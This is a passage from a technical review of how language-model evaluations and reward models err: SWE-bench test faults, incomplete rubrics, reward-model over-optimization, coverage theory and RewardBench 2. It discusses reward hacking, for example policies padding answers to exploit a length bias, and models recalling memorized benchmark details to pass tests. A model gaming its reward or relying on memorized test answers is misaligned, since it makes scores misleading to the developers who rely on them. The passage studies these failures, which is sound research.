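Developers also train models by rewarding responses that match an answer key. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers of mathematics answers handle variations such as units poorly, and *TinyV* (2025) traced most false rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer. Rejecting a correct answer during training teaches the model to avoid that way of answering, so later models may match the key more often without being better at mathematics.

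*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) proposes an easy way to test a checker. The developer rewrites a reference answer in a mathematically equivalent form and sees whether the checker accepts it. Any rejection must be an error, so no person has to judge it. But the test covers only the forms the developer thinks of, and a new model may produce others.

### Code tests written around one fix

Tests that run a model's code don't depend on wording, since two different programs can pass the same test. But the tests may still require details specific to one solution. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports in open-source projects. The model reads the report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. A program then runs tests the model has not seen, many of which came with the human developer's fix.

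OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* warned that SWE-bench's tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which found that many faults had survived. In that audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

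| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the task doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious problems | 5.1% | 7 |

The engineers found faults in 82 tasks, or 59.4 percent of those they reviewed. They reviewed only tasks that were difficult for o3, so this percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 tasks they did not review had no faults, 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty.

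In one faulty task, a tool for drawing diagrams of code ignored Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer had fixed this with a new function called get_annotation. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a model that solves the problem using a different function name fails.

This error affects some models more than others. A model that saw the human fix during training may remember the right name, while an equally capable model that didn't has to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not specify, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software release had introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details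 of some tasks, but OpenAI did not measure how much this kind of advantage changed rankings. The MS MARCO runs that had learned which passages tend to have labels had a similar advantage.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and a review by five engineers per task found 249. The engineers judged that 9.4 percent of all tasks were broken mainly because their tests checked too little. The other broken tasks, about 25 percent of the total, had tests or descriptions that could make a good solution fail. The best models passed 80.3 percent of all tasks, so they must have passed some of these unfair ones, either by inferring the missing details from the surrounding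 code or by having memorized them.

### Tests that accept faulty code

The same tests can also be too weak to catch incorrect patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8 percent of the patches that passed were incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) recommends running all of a project's own tests by default, except those that check things like code style.

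Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to write new tests. The model first added tests for code that the old ones did not reach. It then wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and tests to catch them. Three models voted on whether each patch was really faulty. If a new test rejected a patch voted equivalent to the human fix, another step loosened the test.

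The 30 leading systems produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them. The top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place. About 21 percent of its passing patches failed the new tests, compared with about 16 percent for the system that replaced it in first place. The original top five were within 2.4 points of each other, so this difference in failure rates was enough to reorder them.

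Some of the rejected patches may be acceptable. One task was to change how Django, a framework for building websites, passes a database password to another program. The human fix converts the password to text first, and 25 patches that don't do this failed a new test with a numeric password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention numeric passwords, so reasonable engineers could disagree about whether those patches are wrong.

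Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that additional tests can expose faults that earlier tests missed but can also reject valid patches. They cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were written differently from the developer's own, some changing a different part of the code. They recommend that evaluators report how many valid patches a stricter set of tests keeps, as well as how many faulty ones it catches. Without both figures, readers can't tell whether scores fell because the tests caught more faulty patches or because they rejected more valid ones.

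### Rubrics drawn from sampled responses

For open-ended prompts, evaluators often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that each add or subtract points. TREC's list of six concepts for the golden parachute question was an early example. A response can earn points with many different wordings, but only for qualities the rubric's writers thought of. If they got their ideas from sampled responses, the policies that produced those responses are like contributing systems.

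Suppose a prompt asks how to respond to a rent increase, and every sampled response gives advice on negotiating. The rubric has five criteria, such as a polite tone and a comparison with local rents. A new policy also checks whether the increase is legal. Tenants would value this highly, but no sampled response did it. A complete rubric would add three criteria on legality, with all eight weighted equally.

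| Policy | Listed criteria met | Missing criteria met | Score on the rubric | Score on a complete rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 80% | 50% |
| New | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 60% | 75% |

The rubric ranks the worse policy higher. It can also overrate a new policy. If the new policy invents a law and no sampled response did, the rubric may have no criterion that penalizes it. An expert who writes the criteria from the prompt alone doesn't depend on the sampled policies, but can still fail to foresee a good approach or a new kind of mistake.

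Audits have covered answer keys and code tests more thoroughly than rubrics. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major problems in 25.7 percent of the tasks. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73 percent of the 56 reports they checked, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Problems were most common in safety and alignment benchmarks, at 42.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent in mathematics. About half of the problems in the safety benchmarks concerned the evaluation method, which the researchers link to complex grading with rubrics and model judges. The audit left out benchmarks whose evaluation is inherently subjective, which probably excludes many of the prompts whose rubrics are most likely to be incomplete.

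Evaluators can extend a rubric by comparing a new policy's responses with older ones and adding a criterion for each difference that matters. They must then rescore the older responses. In the rent example, adding the three missing criteria lowers the old policy's score from 80 to 50 percent, so its earlier score can't be compared with the new policy's 75 percent.

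## Reward models scoring policies they were not trained on

Answer keys and rubrics mostly go wrong by rejecting good answers that their writers did not foresee, but a reward model can either overrate or underrate unfamiliar responses. Training on its scores makes overrated responses more common and underrated ones rarer, so people have fewer chances to notice when it has underrated a good response.

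### Why accuracy on one policy doesn't carry over

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Suppose a policy writes answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better because they leave out less. A reward model trained on these answers may learn to add one point per 100 words, and this rule works well on them. If a new policy pads its answers to 600 words, the rule scores them four points above a 200-word answer, even if readers like them less. If another policy learns to say everything in 60 words, the rule scores its answers too low.

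The usual accuracy check, on judged pairs held back from training, misses both errors because the old policy wrote those pairs too.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains why more judgments of the same kind may not help either. A reward model is simpler than the preferences it is trained to predict, so it can't match them everywhere, and training makes it fit best where the judged responses are. Suppose quality rises up to 300 words and then falls, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. A line fitted to answers of 50 to 200 words slopes up, while one fitted to answers of 400 to 800 words slopes down. Even unlimited judgments of the short answers would only make the upward slope more precise, and the model would still score long answers higher as they got worse.

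Training then magnifies the errors. Developers usually want a policy that earns a high reward but stays close to the starting policy, and the exact solution to this problem is

$$\pi_{new}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{old}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

β sets how strongly the method holds the policy to its starting point. If β is 0.1, overrating a response by 0.5 makes it e⁵, or about 148, times too likely relative to other responses. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) therefore points out that a small average error on the starting policy's responses does not guarantee a good trained policy. The paper's proofs cover only a simplified network and reward, but this point depends only on the exponential relationship between a response's reward and its probability.

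### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Theorists measure coverage by how much more likely a response can be under the new policy than under the old one:

$$C=\max_{x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi_{new}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{old}(y\mid x)}$$

A small C means good coverage. It is 1 if the policies are identical, and infinite if the new policy can produce a response that the old one never would. C is also the largest possible importance weight. It is a stricter standard than Landesberg and Narayan's, which measured only the share of old responses that were typical of the new policy.

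The ratio C limits how much a reward model's error can grow, because the average squared error on the new policy's responses is at most C times the average on the old policy's. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by one point and scores all others exactly right. If that kind makes up 1 percent of the old policy's responses, the average squared error on those responses is only 0.01. If it makes up half of the new policy's responses, C is at least 50 and the error rises to 0.5.

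For best-of-N sampling, C is at most N. For a policy that training has changed, it can be enormous when responses are long.

In the theory of learning from stored preferences, the guarantees depend on the degree of coverage. The first three rows of this table assume that C is not too large and that the reward estimates are accurate on the old responses.

| What the old policy covers | What training on its judged responses can achieve |
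|---|---|
| Every possible policy | Close to the best policy, with or without a separate reward model |
| Every policy near the starting one | Close to the best policy with a reward model, but not necessarily without one |
| The best policy | Close to the best policy with a pessimistic method, but not necessarily with an ordinary reward model |
| Not even the best policy | No guaranteed improvement on the old policy |

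The first two rows come from *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), which compares reinforcement learning from human feedback with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π_new/π_old) as a response's reward and adjusts the policy until these rewards match the judgments.

Song and colleagues' proof uses three possible responses. As a simple example, suppose the starting policy writes only the first two, each half the time, and judges like them equally. The best policy would keep these probabilities. But DPO's formula depends only on the ratio between them, so it fits the judgments equally well if both fall to 45 percent and the other 10 percent goes to the third response, which nobody has judged.

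Reinforcement learning limits this problem because the new policy writes responses during training, and a penalty discourages those that the starting policy would rarely write. The penalty needs no new judgments. Song and colleagues added this penalty to DPO and tested the result on summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent, and the policy stayed closer to the starting policy.

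The penalty is usually based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(π_new/π_old) over the new policy's responses. Because it is an average, it can be small even when C is huge. Suppose a new policy writes one particular response 1 percent of the time, the old policy writes it once in a billion samples, and nothing else has changed. The KL divergence is 0.15, less than for best-of-2 sampling, but C is ten million. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C is reasonably small for every policy near the starting one.

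For the last row, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a related limit for any method that uses only stored preferences, where the relevant coverage is that of the model that wrote the stored responses. A developer who trains one model on public judgments of another model's responses can therefore have poor coverage from the first step, even if training barely changes the policy.

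These are worst-case results, and real reward models often extrapolate correctly. Song and colleagues give an example of correct extrapolation. Three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the starting policy writes each a third of the time, but the dataset leaves out the third, which is the best. If judges prefer the second response to the first, the fit puts more weight on the second feature, which the third response has most of. For instance, moving one unit of weight from the first feature to the second changes the three probabilities to 9, 24 and 67 percent, so the best response becomes the most likely although nobody judged it. But if the third response were bad, the same fit would wrongly raise its probability just as much.

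### How far a policy can follow its reward model

*Over-optimization* means raising the predicted reward so far that true quality stops improving or falls. To measure it without paying human raters, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of the labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

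True reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the strength of the penalty. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, true reward peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 when N is 60,000. If predicted reward kept rising in proportion to d, it would go from 2.5 to 3.16 over the same range, so the gap between predicted and true reward would grow from 1.25 to 2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with N up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

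The winner's curse explains only part of the gap. If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute its fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size did little better than chance. The gap between predicted and true reward was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the true reward at a given distance from the initial policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

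Over-optimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows that performance in these methods rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its starting point.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of more judgments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the most that any policy can gain over the starting policy is

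$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so any response outside the comparisons has average expected quality. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing among judged responses, and the best of n normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average.

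To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and found the best N for each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The peak true reward closely followed the square root of log M. According to that curve, doubling the comparisons to 600,000 would raise the peak by only about a tenth as much as the 500-fold increase did.

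The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 percent of the variation, compared with 99.2 percent for the formula. The researchers also located each peak using the true judge, which a developer would not have. All the judged responses came from one policy, so the slow growth applies to adding prompts for that policy. Judgments on other policies' responses might help more.

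### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

If a reward model fits best on responses like those it was trained on, a developer can try to refit it as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* does this with importance weights. After a stage of training, the developer refits the reward model on the original judgments, giving more weight to pairs of responses that the current policy is more likely to write than the policy that produced them. To weight a pair, the developer divides each response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the original one, then multiplies the two ratios. The developer then trains the policy against the new reward model and repeats the cycle. The method needs no new responses or judgments.

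In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions in place of text, the first reward model was accurate near the starting policy but quickly became inaccurate as the policy moved away from it. Training with that model alone stalled, while three rounds with refitting came close to the best possible reward.

The language experiments covered summarization and a chatbot task, and used scores from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how often this model scored the policy's response above a reference response.

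| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | DPO | Refitting, two stages | Refitting, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 43.7% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 76.1% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 70.3% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 12.4% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
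| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains over standard reinforcement learning were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. When GPT-4.1 nano judged summaries in both training and the final evaluation, the win rate rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent with three stages. Only the first row averages several runs.

The reweighting probably did not cause most of this, though. Importance weights for text vary enormously, so the researchers flattened them by raising each to the power 0.001. This turns a weight of one million into 1.014 and a weight of one millionth into 0.986, so all pairs counted almost equally. The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each stage measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate experiment on summaries, standard training won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Changing the penalty's reference policy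 while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three. These are single runs, and repeated runs of the full method in the main experiment had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points, so the 1.1 points gained by refitting the reward model in the two-stage version could easily be chance.

The method also requires the probability of every judged response under the policy that wrote it. Developers usually lack these probabilities for responses written by people or by other companies' models, so the method is hard to use with a preference dataset from many sources. The search experiments suggest that this kind of dataset is better for reuse.

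### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

A developer can also lower the score of any response when judges have rated few like it. Suppose judges found 700 of 1,000 responses of kind A acceptable, and three of four responses of kind B. The estimates are 0.70 and 0.75, so a rule that compares the estimates picks B. But the margin of error is about 0.03 for A and 0.42 for B. A *pessimistic* rule compares the lower ends of these ranges, 0.67 and 0.33, and picks A.

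*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It proves that, in a case with four possible responses, choosing by the ordinary fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average compared with the best choice, however many comparisons there are, whereas with the pessimistic rule the loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

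*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a limit on the loss from choosing the option with the highest lower bound. If every lower bound is valid, the chosen option's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the difference between the best option's true value and its lower bound. This difference is small if the best option has many judgments and large if it has few. Pessimism avoids a loss of 0.2 if B's true rate is 0.5, but causes a loss of 0.2 if B's true rate is 0.9.

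Zero-filling involves the same tradeoff. It protects a search evaluation from junk but penalizes a new system for finding good documents that its predecessors missed. A pessimistic score is milder because its penalty depends on how uncertain the estimate is, and a very good response can still overcome it. But the penalty is largest for responses unlike the judged ones, which are the responses a novel policy produces.

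Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable with neural networks, and Song and colleagues describe a related one as too demanding for language models. An *ensemble* is a practical substitute. The developer trains several reward models with different random starting points or data, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Because rewards have no natural zero, the developer must first put the models on a common scale, for instance by subtracting each model's average reward for the starting policy. Suppose three reward models score four responses.

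| Response | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and decent | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unfamiliar and good | 1.5 | 0.4, 1.4, 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Unfamiliar and bad | 0.2 | −0.1, 1.3, 3.0 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Among the first three responses, the bad one has the highest mean score and the decent one has the highest minimum score. Choosing by the minimum avoids a serious mistake but misses the best response. When the padded response is included, it ranks first by both measures, because all three models learned the same wrong rule about length. Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share, and models trained on the same judgments are likely to share many.

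Several research groups have reported that training against ensembles of reward models improves the resulting policy. One of these groups, Eisenstein and colleagues, wrote that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, another name for over-optimization.

A KL penalty is also a form of pessimism. It subtracts β log(π_new/π_old) from each response's reward, so if β is 0.05, a response that has become a million times as likely loses about 0.7 points. Zhu and colleagues think their theory justifies such penalties. Song and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty is too weak for the full pessimistic guarantee, since a policy can stay within a small KL divergence and still make some responses vastly more likely.

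### Good responses that score too low

Preferences determine only differences in reward between responses, so overrating one response by a point is the same as underrating all the others by a point. A response can therefore be underrated only relative to other responses. The natural ones to compare against are the old policy's, which people have judged. A new policy's response is underrated if its predicted advantage over the old policy's responses is smaller than its true advantage.

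Training makes underrating much harder to notice than overrating. Suppose 98 percent of a policy's responses are ordinary, with a true and predicted reward of 0. Another 1 percent are padded, with a true reward of 0 and a predicted reward of 0.5. The last 1 percent take an unusual but better approach, with a true reward of 0.5 and a predicted reward of 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential formula gives the following shares after training.

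| Kind of response | Before training | After training on the true reward | After training on the predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 39.6% | 39.6% |
| Padded | 1% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Unusual and better | 1% | 60% | 0.4% |

The two errors are equally large and equally harmful, but padding appears in six out of ten of the trained policy's responses, while the better approach appears in only one out of 250. A developer who asks people to judge a sample of these responses will soon correct the error about padding but will probably never find the one about the better approach.

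Experiments on over-optimization have the same limitation. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. report the true reward of the responses their reward models selected. This shows how bad the selected responses can get, but not how many better ones the reward models rejected.

The evidence for underrating in these studies is indirect. Aouad and colleagues' theory gives every unjudged response the average expected quality, so the best estimate underrates good unjudged responses and overrates bad ones. The theory is only a model, but any predictor that falls back on an average when it has little information will make the same errors.

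The refitting experiments also suggest that some pessimism lowers performance. Moving the KL penalty's reference point added about 8 points to the win rate without any change to the reward model, so the original penalty had evidently kept the policy from responses that the reward model could already score as better. Weakening the penalty instead of moving it also helped, though less than the full method. The penalty caused the problem here, not the reward model's scores, but it had the same effect on good unfamiliar responses as low scores would.

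Answer keys provide stronger evidence of underrating, since one key rejected 82 percent of InstructGPT's correct answers. Reward models don't depend on exact wording in the same way, so this figure should not carry over to them, but it shows how large the error can be when a new system answers in a different form.

To measure underrating directly, an evaluator has to select responses by their true quality and then check their predicted scores. Aouad and colleagues' design would allow this, since both the judge and the reward model can score all 8,192 responses to a prompt. The evaluator would take the 1 percent that the judge rates highest and check where the reward model ranks them. If many fall in the bottom half, the reward model is underrating good responses, even if its average accuracy is high. But these responses all come from one policy, so the check would cover that policy's rare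 responses but not responses written in another model's style.

### Leaving one generator out

A *leave-one-generator-out test* is much like removing a whole team from a search pool, with a family of models in place of the team. It could work as follows:

1. Collect judgments on responses from several model families to the same prompts, including comparisons between families.
2. Choose one family, D, and set aside every pair that contains a response from D.
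3. Train one reward model on the remaining pairs, and another on an equal number of pairs that include some of D's.
4. Compare both reward models' choices with people's on prompts that neither has seen.
5. Repeat this for each family.

The two models need equal amounts of training data. Removing a family also removes judgments, so the evaluator could otherwise mistake the effect of having less data for the effect of not having seen D.

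Suppose the test includes 100 comparisons between D and an older model, and people preferred D's response in 60 of them.

| Reward model | Chose D when people did | Chose D when people did not | D's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with D | 50 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 58% |
| Trained without D | 38 of 60 | 9 of 40 | 47% |

The reward model trained without D ranks D below the older model, although people preferred D. Its accuracy is 69 percent, compared with 82 percent for the one trained with D. The drop comes mostly from underrating good responses. Withholding D made the reward model miss 12 more good responses and accept only one more bad one.

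Evaluators should report comparisons between two of D's responses separately, because the errors in the two scores may largely cancel, as with runs from one outside team in the 2009 Million Query track. A reward model might rate all of D's responses too low but still rank them well against each other. It could then be useful for best-of-N sampling from D, but not for deciding whether D should replace the older model.

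The test should also include selection, because a reward model can be accurate on D's ordinary responses but inaccurate on the ones it scores highest. If people have rated 16 of D's responses to each prompt, the evaluator can look up the rating of the response each reward model scores highest. Comparing these ratings shows, without new judgments, how much true quality is lost when a reward model was not trained on D's responses.

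The experiments by Gao and colleagues, by Aouad and colleagues and in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* each trained reward models on responses from a single starting policy. They had no second generator to leave out, so they are not tests of this kind. They measure what happens when a policy moves away from its starting point. Responses from another developer's model may differ from the judged responses in other ways from the start.

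Like the search version, the test can understate the problem. If D's developer trained it on another family's responses, judgments of that family's responses may substitute for judgments of D's, and the measured loss will be small. An evaluator who knows of such a connection should withhold both families. Which family a reward model favours may also depend on the model it was built from, so the evaluator should repeat the test with reward models built from different models.

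## Benchmarks that test reward models on stored responses

A leave-one-generator-out test requires new judgments and new reward models, so developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark of stored responses. The score is usually accuracy, the share of prompts on which the reward model ranks the right response first. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark of this kind. Its successor, RewardBench 2, takes about eight minutes to run on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Testing directly how well a reward model trains a policy takes far more compute, because the developer has to train the policy.

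A reward model's accuracy on stored responses can differ from its accuracy on responses from the policy being trained, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of response pairs.

### Two error rates for one reward model

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, expresses this difference as two averages of the same loss. Let ρ be the distribution of prompts, q the source of the stored responses and π the policy:

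$$R_{\text{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)],\qquad R_{\text{own}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\ell(x,y)]$$

Razeghi wrote this for audits of a language model, where ℓ measures how bad a response is. It also works for a reward model if y is a pair of responses and ℓ is 1 when the reward model scores the worse one higher and 0 otherwise. R_fixed is then the error rate on the benchmark, and R_own is the error rate on pairs the policy generated.

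The two can rank reward models differently. Suppose there are only two kinds of pair.

| What is wrong with the worse response | Share of benchmark | Share of policy's pairs | Errors, reward model A | Errors, reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is off topic | 90% | 20% | 5% | 15% |
| It has a subtle mistake | 10% | 80% | 40% | 20% |

A errs on 8.5 percent of the benchmark's pairs and B on 15.5 percent, but on the policy's own pairs, A errs on 33 percent and B on 19 percent. A developer who trusted the benchmark would choose A, even though B is more accurate on the policy's own pairs.

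Razeghi proves that for a loss between 0 and L, the two averages differ by at most 2L times the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example the distance is 0.7, so the limit is 1.4, which is useless because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Because the loss is never negative, a limit half as large also holds, but 0.7 is still far above the actual differences of 0.245 and 0.035. For long responses from different models, the distance is usually close to 1, so developers can't use the formula to decide how far to trust a benchmark score. The formula also assumes that the prompts in the benchmark match those the policy receives, which is rarely true.

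### What RewardBench 2 contains

RewardBench 2 has prompts in six domains. About 70 percent come from people's real conversations with chatbots, and most had not been published before.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question |
| Factuality | 475 | It contains factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | It mishandles a risky request, for instance by complying |
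| Math | 183 | Its answer is incorrect |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule that a program can check |
| Ties | 102 | It is not one of several right answers |

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues tested scored 84.1 percent overall, with 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on precise instruction following. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench.

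In the Ties domain, the reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and the model gives "red" 3.0, "blue" 1.0 and "brown" 0.5. The order is correct, but the gap between "red" and "blue" is four times the gap between "blue" and "brown", so training on these scores would mostly teach a policy to say "red".

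Some of the wrong responses differ from the mistakes a policy would make by itself. For over half of the factuality items, Malik and colleagues told a model to insert subtle errors. They found that reward models did worse on items with only natural errors, so the benchmark probably makes judging factuality look easier than it is during training.

### A good guide to best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict best-of-N results. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other skills. For each prompt, the researchers graded the response to which each of 113 reward models gave the highest score. The correlation between these best-of-N results and the RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87.

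This is strong evidence, but only for one fairly weak policy. The researchers had also tried stronger policies, but these got so many of the 16 responses right that choosing among the responses mattered little. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

### A poor guide to reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

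| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu-based, some preferences deliberately flipped | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Tulu-based, other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

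The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's average by 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 raised it by 6.1. Among the nine reward models in the first row, benchmark scores had almost no relation to how much the policy improved.

Over all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72. Without the three models trained on flipped preferences, it is −0.72, while the correlation with best-of-N is still 0.66. The benchmark can therefore identify a terrible reward model, but it would have misled a developer choosing among the decent ones. The first RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark of stored responses, would have been no better, because the three Llama-based reward models also had the highest scores on both.

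### Unfamiliar responses or something else

Malik and colleagues attribute the poor training results to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, either in the models they were built from (their *lineage*) or in their training prompts. The evidence for lineage is stronger. One Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones were trained with the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based one scored 69.4 on the benchmark and the Tulu-based ones 60.0 and 59.1, but the policy trained with the Llama-based one scored only 56.4, while the other two policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. The two Tulu-based runs shared a recipe and their policies differed by 0.8 points, so the Llama-based run's deficit of three to four points is probably more than noise.

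Unfamiliar responses don't easily explain this gap. The shared preference data included responses from the Tulu model. The best-of-N test also used that model's responses, and the Llama-based reward model chose slightly better there than the other two. If unfamiliarity was the problem, it must have arisen as the policy changed or from the different prompts used in PPO. Over-optimization late in training doesn't fully explain the gap either, because the researchers report the best checkpoint from each run.

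In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight models, each group of reward models ranked responses from its own base model, or from close relatives, slightly higher than other groups did. This preference might help a Tulu-based reward model guide a Tulu policy, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. "Different lineage" also has a narrow meaning here, because Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers used only reward models that tokenize text the same way as the policy. The results therefore don't cover reward models from unrelated families.

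The evidence on prompts is weaker. A Tulu-based reward model trained only on Skywork, another preference collection, produced a policy that scored 58.5. Reward models with the same settings but trained on Tulu data produced policies that scored 59.5 and 60.3. The Skywork data had different responses and labels as well as different prompts, and less than a third as many preferences, so any of these differences could have caused a gap of one or two points.

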